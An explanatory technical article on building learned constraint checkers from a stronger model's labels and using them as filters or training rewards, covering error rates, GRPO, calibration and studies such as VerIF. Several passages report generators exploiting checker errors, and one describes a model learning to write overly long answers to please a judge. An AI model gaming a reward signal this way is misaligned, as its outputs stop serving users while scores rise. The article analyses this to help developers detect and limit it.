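# Training a classifier on a stronger model's labels to check generated text, and how far it can be trusted as a filter or a reward

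## What a learned constraint checker is

A learned constraint checker is a model that reads a complete piece of machine-written text and judges whether it meets a stated requirement, for example, that a summary keeps a neutral tone or that a customer-service reply promises no refund. To build one, developers collect texts, have a larger or more capable language model label each as satisfying or violating the requirement, and train another model, usually a smaller one, to reproduce those labels. They can then use the checker as a filter, which discards outputs that fail, or as a reward, which scores outputs during training so that the model writing them learns to produce more that pass.

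The training step is fine-tuning, which starts with a language model that has already learned to predict words across a very large body of text. It trains the model further on labelled examples of a single task, adjusting its weights until its outputs match the labels. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) puts the number of examples at thousands to millions. A checker's output is a probability f that the text satisfies the constraint. The usual penalty, binary cross-entropy, is −log f when the label is "satisfies" and −log(1 − f) when it is "violates". The penalty for giving a violating text a probability of 0.6 is 0.92, and for 0.99 it is 4.6, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

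### Constraints on a whole text

*Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) defines a constraint as a function C(x, y) that takes an input x and a complete output y and returns 1 or 0. The function needs both because whether a reply breaks a constraint can depend on the input. For example, the refund constraint says that a reply must not commit the company to paying money back. "Yes, of course, by Friday" breaks it if the customer asked for her money, but not if she asked when the parcel would arrive.

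Checking individual words doesn't show whether a text satisfies the constraint either. "I'm afraid I can't promise a refund" satisfies it despite containing both "promise" and "refund", while "You'll see the full amount back on your card" violates it without using either word. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "he's got some attitude!", which has a snarky tone that no single word carries. The paper contrasts such semantic constraints with lexical ones, which are rules about which tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes) may appear at which position. Software can enforce a lexical rule during generation by ruling out forbidden tokens. When a neural network scores the text, nobody knows an efficient way to update the score of a partial text as each token is added. Exact control would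 require scoring every possible continuation, so the practical approach is to check the text after the generator finishes.

A checker that answers only yes or no also needs written rules for awkward cases before labelling starts. Under the judge prompt in *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026), the answer is NO for even minor inaccuracies, and also when the text offers nothing to judge. For example, a one-sentence text fails a criterion that asks whether the second sentence is a compound sentence. Under the refund constraint, however, it makes sense to pass a reply that never mentions money, since it hasn't promised any.

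Some constraints don't need a learned checker. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) calls a constraint hard if simple rules can verify it, as with length, and soft if checking it requires judging meaning, as with style. Meng and colleagues use "soft constraint" differently, to mean a target such as "80% of outputs should be about sports". Peng and colleagues tested code and language models as verifiers on a benchmark where they had to pick which of two responses better followed an instruction. When the worse response broke only hard constraints, code picked correctly 60.6% of the time and the reasoning model QwQ-32B 31.5%. On soft constraints, code scored 13.2% and QwQ-32B 48.1%. Scores can fall below 50% presumably because a verifier gets no credit when it gives both responses the same verdict. Using code for hard constraints and QwQ-32B for soft ones gave 58.1% overall, compared with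 48.6% for code alone and 37.4% for QwQ-32B alone.

The language model did worst on keywords and length, which Peng and colleagues attribute to poor counting. Code counts perfectly and takes almost no compute. Peng's team had another model write the checking scripts, read the scripts by hand, and found almost no errors. The choice between code and a classifier also affects training. In *Instructions are all you need*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) trained a generator with code checks for hard constraints and a classifier for soft ones. When they used the classifier for everything, the generator's score on IFEval, a standard instruction-following test, fell by 4.2 points. So if an instruction asks for a polite reply of under 100 words, code should count the words and the learned checker should judge only the politeness.

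### Four parties and the gaps between them

The generator is the language model whose outputs need checking. The stronger model writes the labels, and the checker learns from them. The true label, which the checker is meant to predict, is the verdict of a person who reads the constraint carefully. Since nobody can read everything, developers often replace the person with a reference judge, which is a judge or panel of judges that they keep out of training and use only for measurement. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls true reward an idealization that expert review or independent tests only approximate, and asks that a study state what its independent evaluation measures.

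Three gaps can arise between these parties. The first is between the written constraint and the intention behind it. The company that forbids refund promises probably wants no unauthorised commitments of any kind, yet a reply offering store credit for the full price may well satisfy the wording. A reply that says only "Thank you for your message" also satisfies it, without helping the customer. Even a perfect checker can't narrow this gap, because the true label follows the written constraint.

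The stronger model can also mislabel text. It might label "approved refunds arrive within five days" as a promise, when a careful reader would see a conditional statement of policy. If it does this consistently, the training data will contain a systematic error that the classifier can learn.

Finally, the checker's judgments can differ from the stronger model's. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes this problem for traditional safety classifiers, which aren't given the policy behind their labels and have to infer it from what the examples in each class have in common. If most violating replies in the training set contain "full refund", a checker can do well by learning to detect that phrase. Some checkers, including the classifier of Ren and colleagues, receive the constraint as input along with the response. Even then, they learn how to apply its wording from the labels.

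Only the rate at which the checker and the stronger model disagree is easy to measure, because both can label any number of texts, but it is a poor measure of the checker's accuracy. Suppose the stronger model errs on 5% of texts and the checker disagrees with it on 3%. The checker's error rate could be anywhere from 2%, if every disagreement corrects one of the stronger model's mistakes, to 8%, if every disagreement is on a text the stronger model labeled correctly.

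### Why not ask the stronger model every time?

A trained checker can disagree with the stronger model that labeled its training data, a gap that calling the stronger model directly would avoid, so training one needs a justification. The most obvious reasons are cost and speed. Peng and colleagues trained with 32 prompts per step and 16 outputs per prompt, so 512 texts had to be judged before each update to the generator. QwQ-32B, running on eight GPUs, took about 180 seconds to judge each batch, roughly 80% of the time for each step. A small classifier can return a verdict in a fraction of a second.

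Another reason is stability, because hosted models change and providers do not always let users keep an old version. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 as the judge of a fixed pool of proposals and changed nothing else in the pipeline. Of the proposals in the top 30%, 59% changed, and the new judge gave 93% of the pool the same score. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automated essay scoring, a provider withdrew one of the judges between the Portuguese and English rounds of data collection. The audit also tested for silent drift, where a model's behaviour changes but its name does not, and refuted that hypothesis, so the danger is easy to overstate. Stability is a reason to hold the weights of a model of any size, not just a small classifier. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points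 out that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines has a known version that is fixed by definition.

Hosted judges can also give different verdicts on the same text. Language models normally pick words with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated the same judgements and counted how often the verdict flipped. At temperature 1, the rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. At temperature 0, which should remove the randomness, the rates were still 2.8% and 7.9%, probably because of rounding and batching on the provider's servers. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) raises a similar objection to letting a model judge its own output, because the same text can pass in one run and fail in the next, with no recorded threshold that would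 let anyone reproduce the decision.

A checker also yields a score. The judge prompt in *Rubrics to Tokens* allows only YES or NO, so a close call looks the same as an obvious one. A classifier produces two raw numbers, one for "satisfies" and one for "violates". Ren and colleagues exponentiate both, then divide the first result by the sum of the two to get a probability for "satisfies". A developer can accept only texts above, say, 0.9, or use the probability itself as the reward.

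An alternative to training a classifier is to give a reasoning model the written policy along with each text and have it reason its way to a verdict. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, works this way. Changing the policy then means editing a document, whereas a trained classifier would need new labels and retraining. But safety reasoning can take a lot of compute, up to 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's launches that year. OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform the reasoning model, and in its own systems it uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content the slower model should review. A trained checker makes most sense for a constraint that won't change and needs to be tested many times.

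### The checker as a filter

A filter leaves the generator unchanged. The generator writes a reply, the checker scores it, and the system sends the reply, discards it or asks for another. With a perfect checker, violating texts drop to probability zero and satisfying texts keep their probabilities relative to one another. Meng and colleagues write this as p(y|x)·C(x, y) / R(x), where p is the generator's distribution, C(x, y) is 1 if the text satisfies the constraint and 0 otherwise, and R(x) is the probability that one of the generator's outputs satisfies it. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) notes that trained classifiers in general only approximate the true association between a text and an attribute, so a filter built on a real checker also keeps texts that the checker wrongly accepts. The number of drafts needed depends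 on how often the generator satisfies the constraint unaided. If the checker accepts four drafts in five, each accepted text takes 1.25 drafts on average, compared with a thousand if it accepts one in a thousand.

A related method, best-of-n selection, draws n outputs for the same prompt and returns the one with the highest score. If the checker gives only a yes-or-no verdict, the system returns any accepted output, if there is one. A graded score also ranks the accepted outputs, so a larger n favours texts with more extreme scores.

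### The checker as a reward

When the checker is used as a reward, its verdicts change the generator itself. In reinforcement learning, the generator, called the policy, writes an output, a reward function scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. For general-purpose assistants, the score usually comes from a reward model trained on human rankings, but here it comes from the checker. Ren and colleagues average over the constraints in an instruction, counting 1 or 0 for each hard constraint and the classifier's probability for each soft one. A reply that passes two hard constraints and gets 0.9 and 0.3 on two soft ones earns 0.8. What the policy learns carries over to new prompts, including what it learns from the checker's errors. A filter can only pass bad texts that the generator happened to write, but training on a reward can make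 the policy write more of them, which is called exploitation.

Most experiments in this field use the Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) algorithm, which *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes in four steps.

1. Draw a group of outputs from the policy for one prompt.
2. Score each output.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage.
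4. Adjust the weights to make outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If the checker accepts 12 of 16 replies to a complaint, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted reply gets an advantage of +0.58 and each rejected one gets −1.73. Older methods train a separate value model to predict the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group's mean. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies division by the standard deviation as what distinguishes GRPO from other methods without a value model. With yes-or-no rewards, every advantage is zero when all the outputs in a group pass or all fail, so the reward provides no training signal, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes.

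A policy trained only to maximise reward can lose abilities it had at the start. The standard measure of how far it has moved from the starting model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over texts the trained policy writes, of the logarithm of each text's probability under that policy divided by its probability under the starting model. It is zero when the two are identical. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the objective that many training methods share, which is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

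The same measure applies to selection. A filter that keeps 78% of outputs makes each kept text 1/0.78 = 1.28 times as probable as before, a divergence of log 1.28, or about 0.25. For best-of-n, Beirami and colleagues proved that log n − (n − 1)/n, which researchers had long quoted as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. It comes to 1.84 for n = 16. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Even with a very large n, selection can at most return the good one every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69. Selecting on yes-or-no verdicts limits the divergence in the same way, while a graded score allows finer distinctions but removes that limit.

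### Error rates and a running example

Suppose a company's generator has written 10,000 customer-service replies that must satisfy the constraint "promises no refund", and careful readers would find that 8,000 do. The checker's verdicts are as follows.

| True label | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies the constraint | 7,600 | 400 | 8,000 |
| Violates the constraint | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
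| Total | 7,800 | 2,200 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of the generator's texts that satisfy the constraint before any filtering or training, here 80%. The false-reject rate (FRR) is the share of satisfying texts that the checker fails, here 400 of 8,000, or 5%. The false-accept rate (FAR) is the share of violating texts that the checker passes, here 200 of 2,000, or 10%. The FAR is easy to confuse with the share of accepted texts that violate the constraint, which is 200 of 7,800, or about 2.6%.

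Plain accuracy is 94%, but this overstates how good the checker is, because a program that accepted everything would reach 80%. A better single measure is Youden's index, J = 1 − FAR − FRR. It equals the acceptance rate for satisfying texts minus the acceptance rate for violating ones, here 95% − 10%, so J is 0.85. A perfect checker has J = 1. The program that accepts everything has an FRR of 0 and an FAR of 1, so its J is 0 and its output carries no information about whether a text satisfies the constraint. A negative J means that the checker accepts violating texts at a higher rate than satisfying ones. Rad and colleagues use J to describe how noisy rewards affect training.

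Papers name these errors inconsistently. Rad and colleagues treat acceptance as the "positive" outcome, so their false positive is a false accept. In moderation classifiers, the positive outcome is usually a violation, so a false positive is a false reject. Converting all results to FAR and FRR avoids this confusion.

All of these rates are averages over the texts in the table, so they can hide a pattern in the errors. The 200 bad replies that the checker accepted might be scattered borderline cases, or they might all be versions of "we'll make sure you're not out of pocket", a phrase it accepts every time. The FAR is 10% and J is 0.85 in both cases.

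## Building a checker from a stronger model's labels

A checker may accept an indirect promise such as "we'll make sure you're not out of pocket" every time because the written constraint doesn't cover indirect promises, the training texts don't include any, or the stronger model labelled them wrongly. These problems all arise before fine-tuning, so most of the steps in building a checker concern the constraint and the data.

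1. Write the constraint so that two careful people would reach the same verdicts.
2. Split it if it contains several requirements.
3. Move whatever code can test into code.
4. Sample texts from several generators, including the one that the checker will filter or train.
5. Make sure that enough of the texts violate the constraint.
6. Ask the stronger model for a reason and then a verdict on each text.
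7. Set aside some prompts, with all their texts, for testing.
8. Fine-tune the checker on the rest.

### Writing and splitting the constraint

Two people can apply even a rule as simple as "promises no refund" differently. One might fail "I'll ask my manager to approve your refund" because it raises the customer's hopes, while the other passes it because it commits the company to nothing. To find such cases early, two people can judge a hundred or so replies separately, compare their verdicts and add a sentence to the rule for each kind of disagreement. When most replies satisfy the rule, the raw agreement rate overstates how consistently they apply it. If each person passed 80% of replies at random, they would still agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them.

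A rule such as "the reply is polite, answers the question and promises no refund" should become three rules. A rejection under the combined rule doesn't show which part failed, and the labeller has more chances to make a mistake on each label. If a stronger model judges each requirement correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it judges five requirements all correctly only 77% of the time.

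*ACE-RL* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) automated the splitting for long-form writing. The model Qwen3-235B-A22B turned each of 32,000 instructions into a checklist averaging about 5.5 items. For a request to design storage for seven disks, one item covers whether the two smallest disks serve as boot devices, as the user wanted. Another covers whether the design allows for future expansion, which the stronger model inferred. During training, a verifier model marks each item as fully, partially or not met, for 1, 0.5 or 0 points, and the reward averages these points. Training with this reward raised a seven-billion-parameter generator's score on WritingBench, a test of writing, from 57.0 to 78.6. A reward from a language model judging general quality raised it to 70.3. The *ACE-RL* reward also included a separate score for length, so the checklist may not explain the whole difference. Inferred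 items are also risky because the generator learns to satisfy the stronger model's guesses about what users want. When a company has its own constraint, a person can read and approve every item.

Once constraints are separate, developers can recombine them, but no text could satisfy some of the combinations. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) kept a dictionary of conflicting constraints so that their training prompts never paired them. For their benchmark, they had people check that each constraint suited its prompt, since a rule about code makes no sense in a request for a summary.

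### Moving hard constraints into code

Peng and colleagues used a language model both to sort constraints and to write the checking scripts. They prompted the model to sort each constraint into one of three groups: those that simple lexical rules can decide, those that require understanding, and meaningless entries such as "NA". Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then writes a short Python function for each constraint in the lexical group. For "No more than 800 words", the function is a single line that splits the text at spaces and counts the pieces.

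The script also has to count the right thing. An example in the team's prompt tests whether "huge" appears three times by searching for those four letters, so it would also count "hugely". Such mistakes are easy to spot, so it is worth reading every script. Some format rules, such as requiring a hierarchical structure, are hard to test with a simple script, and Peng's team left these to the language model.

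A script can also return a graded score. Chen and colleagues give a text full marks for length if it deviates from the target length by a fraction δ no larger than a tolerance Δ. Beyond that, the score is exp(−α(δ − Δ)), where α sets how fast it falls. This rewards the generator for getting closer to the target even when the text is still outside the tolerance, which a pass-or-fail limit wouldn't do.

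### Collecting texts, including violations

Each generator repeats certain phrases, so a checker trained on texts from only one may learn that generator's way of breaking the constraint and miss others. Using several generators reduces this risk. They should include the generator that the checker will filter or train, because the checker has to catch its mistakes.

Violations may be scarce. In the running example, 2,000 of the 10,000 replies violate the constraint. A generator that violates it once in a hundred replies would produce only 100 violations in 10,000, which is probably too few to cover the many ways of promising money. Developers can get more by sampling weaker generators, by choosing prompts that invite violations, such as furious complaints, or by instructing a generator to violate the constraint. Instructed violations tend to be blatant, so it helps to ask for subtle ones.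 The same generator should also answer the same complaints with replies that satisfy the constraint, because otherwise the checker might separate the two classes by style alone.

When prompts contain several constraints, texts that satisfy all of them can be the minority. Pyatkin and colleagues gave five models prompts with up to five constraints each, all checkable by code. The share of responses that satisfied every constraint ranged from 6% for Llama3-8b to 26% for Qwen-72B.

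Adding violations also changes the meaning of the checker's score. A checker trained on equal numbers of satisfying and violating replies produces scores that assume half of all replies violate the constraint. If 80% of the generator's replies actually satisfy it, the odds that a given reply does so should be four times as high as the score implies. A score of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1, then corresponds to a probability of 0.8, and a score of 0.2 corresponds to 0.5. This correction assumes that the added violations resemble natural ones, which may not be true of violations written on instruction. It doesn't change the ranking of texts, so it matters mainly when developers choose a threshold.

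### Labelling the texts and holding some out

The labelling prompt contains the written rule, a few borderline examples with their correct verdicts, the input and one text to label. It tells the stronger model to give a reason before its verdict, because language models generate text in order and the reason can influence the verdict only if it comes first. The reasons also help when a person disagrees with a label and wants to know where it came from.

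The order of the answer options can also affect the verdict. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested a 27B model as a judge by reading the probabilities it gave to the letters of the answer options. On PPE, a benchmark of model-written answers, accuracy was 5.4 points lower with one fixed order than when they averaged over both orders. Asking once with "satisfies" first and once with "violates" first, then averaging, doubles the compute but removes most of this bias.

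Before fine-tuning, developers should set aside a test set, splitting the data by prompt. Suppose the data contains 16 replies to one complaint about a broken kettle. If 12 go into training and four into the test set, the checker will have trained on the complaint and on near-copies of the test replies, so its test score will be too high. All 16 should go into the same set. If the checker takes the constraint as part of its input, developers should also hold out whole constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues found that many leading generators scored above 80% on IFEval, which uses 25 constraint templates, but that most fell below 50% on 58 new constraints. Checkers may overfit to familiar constraints in the same way.

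### VerIF as a worked case

VerIF follows most of this procedure, using code to check the hard constraints and the reasoning model QwQ-32B to check the soft ones. Peng's team also measured how much a generator's performance drops when a small checker replaces QwQ-32B in its reward.

The team took 25,000 existing instructions with their responses and had Llama3.1-70B-Instruct write constraints that each response already met, for example on tone. Scripts added length limits based on the actual length of the response. Impossible combinations are unlikely because the existing response should satisfy all the constraints. After the team dropped instructions with fewer than two constraints, about 22,000 remained for training generators. They had 6.2 constraints each on average, and 77.7% of the constraints were soft.

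To train the checker, the team built another 20,000 instructions and added complex ones from two public collections, one of which contains real conversations with chatbots. Six models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters wrote the responses. QwQ-32B then worked through each response step by step and gave a verdict, which produced about 130,000 examples. QwQ-32B makes labelling errors, and it judged some of its own responses because it was also one of the six models. Tulu 3 SFT, the generator the team later trained, wrote none of the responses.

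The checker started as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. The team fine-tuned it on the examples for two passes, with 64 examples per update and roughly 4,100 updates in total. They called the result IF-Verifier-7B. Like QwQ-32B, it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

To test the checker as a reward, the team trained Tulu 3 SFT with GRPO three times, changing only the judge of the soft constraints. Code checked the hard constraints in every run. The five benchmarks in the table below measure how well the generator follows instructions. Multi-IF uses multi-turn conversations, SysBench uses system prompts, and FollowBench and CFBench cover a wide range of constraint types.

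| Judge of soft constraints | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | SysBench | FollowBench | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 33.2 | 62.0 | 63.0 |
| The 7B model without fine-tuning | 77.1 | 49.0 | 42.7 | 62.0 | 72.0 |
| IF-Verifier-7B | 80.0 | 52.7 | 49.5 | 68.8 | 70.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 54.0 | 54.7 | 68.6 | 72.0 |

Peng and colleagues call IF-Verifier-7B competitive with QwQ-32B, which is fair on some benchmarks. The two are level on FollowBench. On IFEval, however, fine-tuning closed only 2.9 points of the 7.4-point gap between the original 7B model and QwQ-32B, and on CFBench the fine-tuned checker did slightly worse than the original. IFEval is an odd test of a checker for soft constraints, because short programs can verify everything in it. The team also used IFEval to choose which version of each generator to keep, so the IFEval scores are probably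 a little high. All these figures measure the generator trained on the checker's verdicts, so they don't give the checker's FAR or FRR.

IF-Verifier-7B judged a batch of 512 texts in 120 seconds on one GPU, while QwQ-32B took 180 seconds on eight. The smaller model therefore used one-twelfth of the GPU time, but it finished only a third sooner because it still has to write out its reasoning for every text.

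When the non-reasoning model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the soft constraints, the generator scored 76.9 on IFEval, no better than with the original 7B reasoning model, which is a tenth of the size. The team thinks this is because VerIF asks for one verdict on all of an instruction's soft constraints together, which takes step-by-step reasoning. This supports asking for a reason before the verdict, and also judging one constraint at a time. In another run, with no judge for the soft constraints, the generator scored 59.0 on CFBench, four points below its score before training.

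### Three forms of checker

IF-Verifier-7B generates reasoning before its answer, but a checker can also be much simpler, such as an encoder with a classification head. An encoder is a language model that processes a whole text at once and produces a list of numbers representing it, rather than more text. The classification head, a small layer on top, converts that list into two raw numbers, one for "satisfies" and one for "violates". Encoders commonly have a few hundred million parameters or fewer, so they can check large volumes of text with little compute.

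Another option is an ordinary language model that takes the constraint and the text as input and outputs a single token, YES or NO. It usually holds more knowledge than an encoder because it is larger, and its prompt can contain any constraint, so one checker can handle many constraints. A reasoning checker is the slowest of the three, but it suits constraints that take several steps to judge, such as whether a reply is consistent with a four-page returns policy.

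| Form | Training loss | Source of the score | Cost per text | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with a classification head | Cross-entropy on the label | The head's two raw numbers, converted to a probability | One pass through a small model | One fixed constraint and very many texts |
| Language model with one verdict token | Cross-entropy on the verdict token | Probability of YES divided by the total for YES and NO | One pass through a larger model | Many constraints, or one that needs general knowledge |
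| Model that reasons before its verdict | Cross-entropy on every token of the reason and verdict | The verdict, or the share of YES over repeated runs | One pass to read the text, then one for each token written | Constraints that take several steps to judge |

These categories can overlap. For example, a large language model with a classification head has broad knowledge and can produce a graded score in one pass.

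### Losses and scores

All three forms use cross-entropy, but they can apply it to different targets. As before, f is the checker's probability that a text satisfies the constraint. On a hard label c, which is 1 for "satisfies" and 0 for "violates", the loss is

L = −c log f − (1 − c) log(1 − f).

If the stronger model provides a probability q instead, it can replace the label:

L = −q log f − (1 − q) log(1 − f).

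This loss is lowest when f = q, so the checker learns to be as unsure as the stronger model. For a borderline reply with q = 0.7, the loss is 0.61 if the checker also gives 0.7, and 1.39 if it gives 0.99. Rounding 0.7 up to a hard label of 1 would reward the checker for being certain. Using a single random verdict, which is YES 70% of the time, does less harm because the hard-label loss averaged over many such verdicts equals the loss on q. The checker then has the same target but needs more examples to learn it.

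If a model answers immediately, developers can get q from the probabilities of the YES and NO tokens. This doesn't work well with a reasoning model, because once it has written that the reply breaks the rule, it will give NO a probability close to 1 even if the case was borderline. Running the model ten times and counting the YES verdicts is slower but reflects the model's uncertainty better.

For a checker that reasons, the loss is a sum over all the tokens w₁, w₂, … that the stronger model wrote:

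L = −Σ log p(wₜ | x, y, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where x is the input, including the constraint, and y is the text to judge. If the reason has 300 tokens and the verdict has one, the verdict contributes one term in 301. Training therefore mostly teaches the checker to write like the stronger model, and the loss can be low even if many verdicts are wrong. Developers need to measure the accuracy of the verdicts separately.

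A language model can also rate a text, say from 1 to 5. Taking the most probable rating discards information, so developers often use the expected score:

s = Σ k·p(k) / Σ p(k),

where p(k) is the probability of the token for rating k, and the sums run from 1 to 5. If the model gives 0.2 to a rating of 3, 0.5 to 4 and 0.3 to 5, the expected score is 4.1, while the most probable rating is 4. Two replies that would both receive a 4 can now get different scores. The average also hides something, because a model torn equally between 1 and 5 produces the same score as one that is sure of 3.

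Graded scores matter most when the checker serves as a reward. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures how well a judge separates the replies in a group by counting the pairs that receive identical rewards. If a yes-or-no checker accepts 12 of 16 replies, all 66 pairs of accepted replies and all six pairs of rejected replies are tied, so the generator can't learn which reply was better in 72 of the 120 pairs. Using the checker's probability as the reward instead breaks nearly all these ties.

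But some of the distinctions it adds will be meaningless. Suppose half the replies in a group score 0.98 and half score 0.99. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which here is 0.005, so the replies get advantages of −1 and +1, as large as if half had failed. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training a language model, describes a quick test for judges whose scores vary from run to run. It compares the spread of scores across different responses with the noise in the judge's scoring. If the noise is about as large as the spread, the judge mostly rewards luck. In the report, the test is used only to screen candidates, and subject-matter experts still decide whether a reward measures the right thing. A classifier with fixed weights would pass such a test easily, because it gives the same text nearly the same score every time, but its small differences can still be consistently wrong.

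### Calibrated Decision Rewards

Agnihotri and Kapoor compared ways of getting a score from the same model in mathematics, where an answer key provides the true label. Their "decision model" is a 27B language model with a trained head. It reads a question with named options and returns a probability for each in one pass, without writing anything. For comparison, they gave the same underlying model the same prompt and read the probabilities of the option letters.

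The team then corrected both scores with Platt scaling, which converts a probability p to its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), multiplies the result by a, adds b and converts back to a probability. The team fitted a and b on 1,024 labelled answers, though it found that about a hundred were enough. For the decision model, a was 1.04 and b was −0.56, so a raw score of 0.8 became 0.71. The option-letter scores were more overconfident, and a raw score of 0.8 became 0.55.

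On the PPE benchmark, the decision model ranked a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one 81% of the time, compared with 71% for the option letters. On the part of PPE that tests instruction following, which is closest to constraint checking, the figures were 83% and 69%. An 8B reward model trained on 26 million human and AI preference pairs also reached 71% on PPE overall, but it beat the decision model on two benchmarks where the task is to pick the better of two responses. A checker should therefore be trained on the kind of question it will answer.

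At least part of the advantage came from training the language model itself. When the team fitted a new head to the original model, the mean squared error on PPE was 0.198, compared with 0.177 for a new head on the decision model. This suggests that a developer who freezes the language model and trains only a head loses some accuracy.

The team then tested the checker as a reward by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small generator, with GRPO for 100 steps and measuring its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They left out GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, so small differences in score stayed small.

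| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Option letters, same 27B model | 75.5% |
| Decision model | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random reward is a useful comparison because earlier research found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the reward is meaningless. The decision model's gain is clearly larger than the random reward's and equals the answer key's. Its lead over the option letters is 1.3 points, which could be chance (p = 0.16), so the result doesn't show that better scores produce a better generator. One reason may be that in 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all were wrong, which left little for a finer score to separate.

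A change in who wrote the texts hurt calibration less than a change in the base rate did. The 1,024 answers came from four other models, yet the decision model's probabilities stayed within about 0.07 of the true accuracy on average as Qwen3-1.7B trained, half the error of the option letters. When the team trained only on problems that the generator mostly failed, the average score was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. Correcting the option letters with labels from mathematics raised their calibration error on instruction following from 0.20 to 0.30. A company that adds a new constraint should collect about a hundred labels for it and fit the correction again.

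These results come from one run per reward, with one small generator and one subject, and the judge was about sixteen times the size of the model it trained. The judge also slows training. Scoring 256 answers, each in two option orders, took 146 of the 340 seconds in each step. The authors estimate that a judge that writes 8 to 32 critiques per answer would need ten to a hundred times as much decoding.

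### What large developers used in 2026

Even so, the large developers in Agnihotri and Kapoor's comparison use judges that write out their evaluations. For tasks without a simple test, DeepSeek trains DeepSeek-V4 with a reward model that follows a rubric and writes an evaluation, instead of the usual kind that outputs only a number. The model being trained is also the judge, and DeepSeek applies reinforcement learning to its judging as well as to its other work. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 also critiques its own outputs against rubrics, comparing them in pairs. None of the reports in the comparison states whether the judge's scores are calibrated.

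Moonshot kept the written judgements in its later models and used them more widely. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes rule-based rewards for tasks with verifiable answers and judges that write for general-purpose tasks, including the work of coding and search agents. These judges give fine-grained evaluations of qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and strict instruction following, rather than yes-or-no verdicts. Moonshot uses several rubrics so that the generator can't succeed just by satisfying the quirks of one. *Kimi K3* (2026), the July report on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, covers reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, its judge is an agent that writes a rubric and then ranks the candidates through a tournament of pairwise comparisons.

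Such judges make sense for developers of general assistants, whose requirements are so broad and varied across prompts that labels for each one are hard to collect. A ranking is enough to show which output the generator should prefer, but it doesn't show whether any of the outputs is acceptable. If all 16 replies to a complaint promise a refund, one of them still ranks first. A company that wants to enforce a fixed constraint, or to filter replies before customers see them, needs each text judged on its own.

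Reports on smaller models show some of the practical problems. *Typhoon-S* (2026) describes a generator that learned to write excessively long answers when GPT-4o-mini, which isn't a reasoning model, judged them. Switching to GPT-5-nano, a small reasoning model, reduced the problem. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a purpose-built judge that reasons about two responses, gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. Its developers compared its judgments only with labels from other models, not with human preferences in Indian languages.

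They also tried a 70:30 mix of prompts for the judge and prompts for a yes-or-no verifier. This failed because the pool contained too many problems that the generator almost always solved or almost always missed, and filtering them out changed the proportions. If half of the verifier's prompts are filtered out, for instance, its share falls from 30% to about 18%. Training against the judge also made the model worse at using the correct script. When the output was supposed to be in English, the share of responses in the correct script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the model often copied the Indian-language source instead. A few lines of code can tell the Latin alphabet from Devanagari, so the correct script was a hard constraint that needed its own check.

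## Errors in the labels and how they reach the checker

A checker is trained on all of the stronger model's labels, including the wrong ones. Strong models often pass text that breaks a constraint and seldom reject text that satisfies one, so their labels tend to be too lenient. Whether the checker repeats these errors depends mostly on whether they follow a pattern it can learn.

### How often strong models mislabel constraints

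Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, tested judges on 842 instructions from real chatbot use and earlier benchmarks. Sixteen models wrote 6,011 responses. Scripts checked some of the instructions' constraints, and pairs of trained annotators judged the rest, with a third person settling disagreements. The responses followed 74.6% of the constraints. Each judge received an instruction, a list of its constraints and a response, and decided whether the response followed each constraint.

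The team reports F1 scores, which for "violated" are the harmonic mean of the share of violated constraints that the judge catches and the share of its "violated" verdicts that are right. A separate group of people scored 0.923 for "followed" and 0.744 for "violated". Gemini-3-Pro, the best model, scored 0.909 and 0.681, and QwQ-32B scored 0.865 and 0.455.

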